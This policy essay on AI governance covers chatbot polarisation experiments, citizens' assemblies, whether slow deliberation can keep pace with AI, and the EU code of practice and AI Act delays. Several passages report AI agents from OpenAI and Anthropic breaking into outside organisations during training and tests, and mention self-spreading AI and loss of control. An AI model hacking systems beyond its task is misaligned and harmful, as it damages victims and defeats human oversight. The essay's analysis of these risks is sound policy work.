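Cross-party coalitions on AI often bring together people whom voters expect to disagree. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment on how voters react when such expectations prove wrong. In the experiment, 1,983 American Republicans and Democrats each discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The researchers varied which party the chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant. They compared the other combinations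 with a chatbot that supported the participant's party and agreed with them.

- A chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced affective polarisation by 11 per cent, mainly because participants felt warmer towards that party. It also reduced the gap they saw between the parties on the issue by 19 per cent.
- A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced affective polarisation by 7 per cent, but mainly because participants felt cooler towards their own side.

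Neither conversation changed participants' opinions on the issue, and participants found both less satisfying than talking to an ally who agreed. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least a month later.

This suggests that when Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsors the SAFE AI Act, Democrats may think better of Republicans for a while. Republicans who oppose the bill may only conclude that Maloy is less like them than they had assumed. But voters hear from politicians far more often than participants heard from the chatbot, so repeated surprises could have a longer effect than one short conversation.

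People may also reject AI in politics before they have tried it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of contact from a political campaign. In both countries, respondents found contact through an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact from a person. They also expected it to do less good, trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns.

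A neutral AI mediator might meet less resistance than a campaign, because a campaign wants votes. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also cite their earlier finding that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by an AI and expected it to be worse. People can therefore prefer a statement that an AI wrote and still distrust a process that depends on AI. That distrust would be especially awkward in a deliberation about controlling AI, because the companies that build the mediators have an interest in the answer.

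### From a recommendation to a law

Ireland has the best-known case of an assembly that changed the law. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, which politicians had long been afraid to address. Sixty-four per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum for May 2018. Sixty-six per cent of voters chose to remove the ban, and parliament legalised abortion that December.

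The assembly probably did not persuade many of those voters, since most had not followed its meetings closely. Irish opinion had also been changing for years. The assembly contributed mainly by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people could discuss the subject calmly and would accept a larger change than party leaders had dared to propose.

Things went much less well in France. President Emmanuel Macron set up a citizens' convention on climate change in 2019 and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. When members complained, he said that something was not the Bible or the Koran just because they had written it. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of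 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

The Irish assembly had one main question on abortion, and its answer led to a referendum, which the constitution required for any change. The French convention gave its long list of proposals to a president who could choose which to adopt. A referendum does not guarantee that a recommendation will be adopted. British Columbia's assembly of about 160 people recommended a new voting system in 2004, and 58 per cent of voters supported it the next year, short of the 60 per cent threshold set by the provincial government.

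Even Ireland has been slow to use a citizens' assembly for AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, was still proposing it in November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses*, 2026).

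The United States has no national referendum, so recommendations from an American assembly would have to go through Congress. A senator who followed them would still face primary voters who had not spent a weekend deliberating with members of the other party. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that most of the public will not study issues in such depth. In Putnam's terms, an assembly could enlarge the American win-set for an AI treaty only if senators thought their own voters would accept its conclusions. The assembly would not directly influence what Beijing accepts.

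Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, examined participatory projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado and found that Americans were willing to accept what deliberative bodies decided. This gives some reason to think voters would do the same in a national dispute in which campaign groups spend heavily, but three cases, two of them in single cities, are thin evidence.

Congress could avoid the French outcome by asking an assembly one narrow question and promising beforehand to vote on its answer. It might ask whether companies should have to report serious AI incidents to the public or only to the government. Members of Congress could still vote no, but they would have to do so on the record.

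## Is there time for slow deliberation?

Ireland legalised abortion about two years after its citizens' assembly first discussed the subject. That was quick for a constitutional change, but critics of slow processes think two years is far too long for AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI capabilities change within months.
2. Broad agreement takes years.
3. Some harms, and some concentrations of power, cannot be undone.
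4. Slow processes will therefore settle the most important questions too late.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes traditional deliberation as ill-equipped for AI's speed and complexity. It points to a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change.

### How fast is AI changing?

The best evidence comes from internal data at the AI developer Anthropic, which the research organisation METR examined from August to October 2026. Benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

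METR thinks AI progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Even at the low end of the range, a two-year process would span 2.6 years of progress at the old rate, and at the high end it would span six.

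Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) gives a widely read blogger's estimates.

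| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
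| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | Same | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it happens this century |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than beating professionals in every office occupation. The experts also answered before METR's report appeared. Their short-term forecasts were already proving too cautious. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that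 superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

The shorter forecasts have been unstable, however. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model projected superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* Four months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for fully automated programming more than a year earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that forecasters' timelines for advanced AI generally shortened in 2023–24, lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in 2026.

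Forecasts of when AI research will be automated shift too much for a government to plan around one date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

AI's capabilities also change faster than its effects on society. Astral Codex Ten gives only an even chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do most of it. Legislators may therefore have years to work out rules on employment. They have much less time for rules on losing control of AI, because OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and tests, before their release.

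### Does agreement have to take years?

Governments adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. The partial test ban took eight years, but negotiators needed only ten days for the final text. Most of the eight years passed before the American and Soviet governments both wanted the deal that was available, so a faster procedure would not have helped.

The same is true of AI. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both governments rejected the proposal quickly, without needing more deliberation.

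Universal agreement is still slow. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes the president of the General Assembly as saying that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". An official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) told the same meeting that binding global rules are essentially unachievable at present. Technical standards move faster, and in March 2025 the ITU adopted one for testing general-purpose models. China actively helps write such standards, which are voluntary but affect what counts as a safe model.

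So agreement does take years for treaties open to every state and for deals that a great power does not want, but the case for this is much weaker for narrow agreements that build on earlier technical work.

### What cannot be undone?

Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development. He assumes that governments would restrain AI by forbidding training above a certain amount of computation and inspecting the large data centres that could carry it out. He classifies 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

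| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that bypass training limits; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
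| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

Better algorithms weaken a limit on training computation even if nobody breaks it. Estimates of how much they reduce the computation needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slower rate, a developer could train an equally capable one two years from now with about 11,000 chips, which would still fill a data centre that inspectors could find. At the faster rate, 28 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary office.

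Most of the reversible developments are political, while the irreversible ones are technical. A government can change its mind about inspections after years of debate, but by then there may be nothing useful left to inspect. Barnett is less pessimistic about concentrated power, since he counts companies' influence as reversible. That may be too hopeful if one company or government gains a decisive lead, because it could use its AI to keep it.

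Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning would justify urgency in any year, whether the danger was months or decades away. His answer is to keep the burden of acting early low: he wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor data centres, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. None of these steps stops anyone from building AI. But keeping chip production concentrated requires export controls, which have already angered the Chinese government, whose cooperation Barnett wants.

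### Which decisions can wait?

Even if some developments are irreversible, some decisions can wait until after them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that people need to solve only alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence could then help with everything else. This is plausible for questions such as how to share new wealth, but it works badly for deciding who may give the superintelligence orders, because somebody will already be giving them when it is asked for advice.

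Slow processes are therefore most likely to come too late for a few decisions: whether to train or release a dangerous model, who controls it, and whether governments track AI chips. By comparison, little would be lost if an assembly spent two years on AI in schools.

### What does haste cost?

Defenders of slow processes argue that rushed rules entrench errors and incumbents and invite the abuse of emergency powers, that people do not obey them, and that the next government reverses them.

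The history of internet law gives some support to the claim about errors. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that early attempts to regulate the internet sometimes went too far. In February 1996, for example, the United States banned "indecent" material that children might see online, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban 16 months later. Another section of the same law protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is still in force thirty years later, although politicians in both parties want to change it.

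Extra time allowed the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, the ones that now matter most. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for them, and negotiators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yet an expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI governance, pointed out that even after years of drafting, many people considered the Act rushed and too early.

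Haste can help incumbents because large companies have draft rules ready when legislators do not. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks, and that Amodei's proposals might serve to forestall government regulation. But a slow process also favours those who can keep attending meetings for years, and Barnett expects AI companies to become more powerful in the meantime.

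The claim that slow deliberation improves compliance has the least evidence. In spring 2020 most people in many countries obeyed lockdown rules that governments had written within days. Companies probably respond more to inspections and fines than to the time legislators spent on a law. Consent matters more between states, where nobody can enforce a rule against a great power. The UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the Baruch Plan in under seven months without winning Soviet support, and the plan never took effect.

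Reversal is a real danger, but it depends less on speed than on whether a policy is protected by a law that only Congress can repeal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The nuclear agreement with Iran took about two years to negotiate, and Trump left it in 2018, less than three years after its conclusion. Neither had such protection. Winning the votes for such a law usually takes time, so this argument is partly right.

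Emergency powers are more worrying. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and set many of its surveillance powers to expire in 2005. It then renewed most of them, and the government used one to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. A government could also use a power to block dangerous AI models to punish a company that had annoyed the president, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons. But a government with no rules will improvise them in a crisis. The danger of abuse is a reason to debate emergency powers slowly and write them before an emergency, with limits and an expiry date.

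### The Collingridge dilemma

The two sides each describe half of a problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, they depend on the technology, and changing it has become expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence.

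*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options, which are to keep the rules flexible or to try to predict early which futures the technology might bring. Past AI forecasts make prediction look unreliable. Flexible rules need a body with the power to change them, such as the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who could change the rules on ozone-depleting gases.

Acting very early can also waste effort. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied those dangers properly. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely.

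### Irreversibility cuts both ways

Economists study the same choice in terms of option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this ability has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. A permanent ban on a type of AI might be irreversible, and so might the harm from allowing it.

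Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new type of AI is dangerous, and that a year of study will settle the question. If the AI is dangerous, waiting a year has a 10 per cent chance of making it too late to act. A permanent ban would forfeit 40 units of benefits. A temporary ban would forfeit 5 units over the year, and the government would make it permanent only if the AI proved dangerous.

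| Choice | Expected loss if the harm is 100 | Expected loss if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, then ban if dangerous | 0.5 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100) = 23 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 68 |
| Temporary ban, then decide | 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 | 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 |

Waiting is the best option if the harm is the smaller one, but the worst if it is the larger one, in which case the temporary ban is best. The temporary ban has this advantage only if the government lifts it when the AI turns out to be safe. If officials always kept it in place, the loss would rise to 45, which is more than the loss from an immediate permanent ban.

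Climate economists have studied a similar trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Realistic climate figures usually favour acting early. AI may combine fast learning with fast tipping points, so the climate result does not apply directly.

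Waiting also has option value only if a government can still act afterwards. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, cites research that treats a delayed decision as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, limits its losses in the meantime and still has a meaningful choice at the end. A parliament that postpones AI rules without tracking chips or requiring incident reports may meet none of these conditions.

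### How long should deliberation last?

A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose the expected loss after t months of deliberation is:

L(t) = 100e^(−0.2t) + ht

The first part is the loss from deciding badly, which falls by about 18 per cent a month as participants learn. The second is the loss from delay, at h units a month. Deliberation should continue until another month would cost as much as it saves:

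- One more month reduces the loss from a bad decision at a rate of 20e^(−0.2t).
- Setting this equal to h gives t = 5 ln(20/h).

| | h = 2 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best duration | 11.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Loss from deciding badly | 10 | 40 |
| Loss from delay | 23 | 37 |
| Total loss | 33 | 77 |

If h is 20 or more, it is best to decide at once. When h rises from 2 to 8, the best duration for deliberation falls from 11.5 months to 4.6. Misjudging h can lead to large losses. Deliberating for 11.5 months when h is really 8 brings a loss of 102, slightly worse than the 100 from not deliberating. Stopping after 4.6 months when h is really 2 brings a loss of 49, 16 more than the minimum.

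If participants learned twice as fast, the best duration at h = 8 would be 4.0 months, hardly shorter than before, but the total loss would fall from 77 to 52.

The most serious omission is a deadline after which decisions no longer matter. Suppose the opportunity to act has about a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each month, and that missing it means a loss of 100, the same as deciding with no deliberation. The best length of deliberation then falls from 11.5 to 5.9 months at h = 2, and from 4.6 to 2.8 months at h = 8. If the loss from missing the deadline is 1,000, no amount of deliberation is worth the risk at either value of h.

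The model also assumes that deliberation always improves a decision, although lobbying or a one-sided discussion could make it worse. It treats each month of delay as equally harmful, which is doubtful if AI progress is accelerating. It allows only one final decision, whereas a government can adopt a provisional rule in a month and spend a year improving it. All the numbers are invented, so the results can't be used to estimate how long a real AI body should deliberate.

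### Can slowing AI buy time?

If AI development slowed, less would be lost with each month of deliberation, and the deadline might come later. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and he lists time for public deliberation among the benefits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that race from AI able to automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If all three followed the common speed limit that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. If only one company chooses to slow down, it achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.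 The White House Accord does not slow the race in the model, since it sets no limit on speed.

Modest restraint gains little time. In Gan's example, cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 per cent delays the final stage by only about four months, because total computing power keeps growing.

How people use the time also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a short delay can make AI much safer if safety research is productive, but that reaching the same level of safety may take years if it is not. In Gan's model, a slowdown with no progress on safety only prolongs people's exposure to the risks of existing models. Delay also postpones any cures that AI might bring. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people alive today should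 often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. That result leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if a catastrophe ended humanity.

A more awkward objection is that the argument is circular. Governments need time to reach an agreement, but they can gain that time only by first agreeing to slow AI down. Two of Amodei's three proposed steps for pacing AI development depend on cooperation between companies or between governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

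Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could begin with a domestic law and extend it abroad later. They argue that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. Gan's two-country model partly supports this. In the model, the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work, so it needs a year to close a six-month gap if the leader stops. A year is enough for a narrow agreement with the groundwork already done, but not for most treaties. Gan also finds that domestic limits can raise global risk if they slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

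A slowdown might not need a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and would both lose everything in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, as in the assurance game. Faster progress on safety makes slowing down more attractive but never rules out racing. Public commitments and outside evaluators could therefore help by changing what each company expects the other to do.

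These replies weaken the objection that the argument is circular. A slowdown requires agreement on what to stop and how to check it, but not on who should eventually control AI or how to share its benefits, so a smaller agreement can give countries time to negotiate a larger one. If both countries also commit to matching safety research, Gan estimates that a pause could last until about month 25 instead of month 19. The political obstacle remains, because a domestic law needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president opposes slowing down.

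Without a slowdown, deliberation would be short of information as well as time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would leave citizens and legislators debating AI with less knowledge of what companies and governments were building.

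## How can many actors decide faster?

Even if nobody slows AI down, governments and companies can agree faster by doing part of the arguing before an emergency and by no longer requiring everyone's active consent to each step. Diplomats and engineers have done both for decades in shipping, trade and internet standards.

### Deciding in advance

Actors can respond faster if they agree on a threshold in advance. They decide what to measure, who will measure it and what must happen when the threshold is crossed, so they don't have to negotiate at that point. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and stricter duties then normally apply.

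Such a number becomes outdated as algorithms improve. A threshold is also weak if the party it restrains can change it. Many AI companies set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks. To measure undisclosed changes, *Silent Revision* (2026) coded 710 entries on these companies' commitments.

A law can also state a general duty and leave the details to a standing body, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause does for gases already on its list. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

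But the standing body may be slow too. The Commission left the technical standards for the Act to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) expected the two organisations to take up to three years, about as long as legislators had needed for the whole Act.

### Needing less consent

Agreement comes faster if silence counts as consent. Under its 1974 convention on ship safety, the International Maritime Organization adopts each amendment with a start date, and the amendment takes effect then unless more than a third of the member states, or states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Under the previous convention, two-thirds of the states had to actively accept each amendment, and no amendment adopted between 1966 and 1973 won enough acceptances. States can still opt out under default consent,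 as the United States did in July 2025 when it rejected changes to the World Health Organization's rules on health emergencies shortly before they would have bound it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further and reversed the effect of the veto. If a party complained that Iran had broken the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

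Governments can also apply an agreement provisionally, before their parliaments ratify it. Twenty-three countries negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and it remained provisional until 1995. The trade-off for starting quickly was that members had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed.

An expiry date makes a hasty rule easier to accept, because a bad rule will end without anyone having to repeal it. But legislators may renew the rule out of habit, as Congress did with most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers, or rivals may let a useful limit lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

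The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, decides by "rough consensus" rather than formal votes. Anyone can join a working group, and its chair declares consensus once the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some members still disagree. One company therefore cannot block a standard by holding out. The method suits questions that a technical test can settle. Adoption is voluntary, however, and can be slow. The Task Force published IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, in 1995, and thirty years later only about half of Google's users connected through it.

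A small group can also start alone and admit others later. Five countries signed the Schengen agreement on open borders in 1985, and 29 now take part. But the founders took ten years to end border checks among themselves, and later members had to accept rules they did not write.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Willing countries would start with common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that each other's systems can process. Chatham House warns that doing this badly could fragment the rules further. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a single UN framework with six annexes, including one on testing frontier models and another on access to computing power. Governments could finish one annex while they still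 disagreed about another.

### The EU's code of practice, timed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best evidence of how quickly a large mixed group can write detailed AI rules. It describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act until the technical standards are ready. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet those duties.

| Date | Event |
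|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The Commission's AI Office invites participants |
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting, with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with a list of six systemic risks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, which divides risks into two tiers |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, which makes the lower tier plainly optional |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters miss |
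| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |

Thirteen independent experts in four working groups led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks. The first draft took 45 days. The final code took a little over nine months and was 69 days late. That is fast for a thousand participants, though nobody could enforce the rules for another year.

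The companies that the code would regulate had more access than others. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that developers attended special workshops with the chairs while civil society could do little more than upvote questions online. A Commission spokesman replied that everyone had the same opportunities, but the Commission's own account confirms that it held separate workshops for developers.

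The US government also sent a letter opposing the code. From the other side, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the member states, protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that the third draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

Each side won something in the final code. It dropped the two tiers of risk that the negotiators had opposed and kept outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but it lost its protections for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodgeri found significant concessions, particularly in the last few months, when the Commission also became less open about the process. They still considered the result an acceptable compromise.

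An official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed the May deadline because participants asked for more time. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (2025) gives other reasons, including an effort to win the support of the largest companies under American pressure. By July, Google, Meta, several European companies and some EU governments were calling for a delay to the Act itself, partly because there was no code, according to The Star's *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025).

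The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, calling the code overreach that created legal uncertainty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

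Google and xAI signed a fairly detailed European code but not the vaguer Paris Declaration. The most likely reason is that the code is backed by the EU's AI Act. A developer that sells in Europe has to comply with the Act anyway, and signing the code makes compliance easier to show.

### How a finished rule slipped

Other parts of the AI Act have fallen behind schedule. In summer 2025 the Commission ruled out pausing the Act, as King & Spalding, a law firm, reported at the time. In November it proposed to postpone parts of it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the largest set of duties was due to begin. Two other law firms, CMS and VdA, list the main changes:

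- Duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- Duties for high-risk AI built into products moved to 2 August 2028.
- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision.
- Developers have until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

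CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities. Companies could reasonably object to duties whose technical details were unfinished. Delegating these details was supposed to keep the law up to date, but it helped to delay it. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and eight months to postpone part of it. A coalition that wants its rules to start on time could write provisional standards into the agreement, to apply if the final ones are late.

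### Does cooperation need a crisis?

Chatham House thinks serious cooperation on AI may have to wait for a crisis, when governments have less time to object and more reason to coordinate. It cites the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but concedes that crises have not reliably produced good rules.

These examples leave out crises that drove governments apart. In March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to issue a joint statement on COVID-19 because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to pass a resolution on the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization. The organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United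 States.

An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than Chernobyl, because its origin may be uncertain. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that one of Hugging Face's founders wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI developer. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent the days before OpenAI's admission planning a response to an American attack.

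### Four months after the July incidents

The incidents of July 2026 are a modest test of the crisis argument, since they injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its own models had broken into three organisations (Sharma, 2026, *From chatbots to hackers*). Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July.

Voluntary measures followed within four months, including the Paris Declaration, the White House Accord and the plan for an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. The UN's scientific panel published its findings in September. President Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October, and it had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces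 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), so its report would be due around 1 February 2027. Some of these measures also had other causes, such as Anthropic's call for slower development.

Binding rules changed much less. After learning of the OpenAI breach, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, but Congress has not passed a law requiring either.

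The EU already had a law but used it slowly. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. That was 126 days after OpenAI's disclosure. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing them on 6 December.

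The crisis argument therefore held up fairly well for voluntary promises and the use of existing powers, but poorly for new obligations. A disaster that killed people might produce more, but it would also give each government a stronger reason to blame the other.

### When a model crosses a danger threshold

Suppose an American company that has signed the EU code sets a threshold for a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Before release, tests show that its new model can do this.

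**Who must be told?** The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. They run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
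- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A test result that harms nobody triggers none of these deadlines. The company must already have told the AI Office roughly when it expected to cross the threshold, but its full report on the model is due only at release, as Torchio and Goodgeri point out. They want interim reports before then.

**Who assesses the danger?** The company assesses it first, against a threshold it set itself. Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop the project, because the company may decide extra safeguards make the risk acceptable. In most cases, outside evaluators also test the model. A scientific panel that advises the EU can send the AI Office a formal alert, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, and the Commission can then run its own evaluation.

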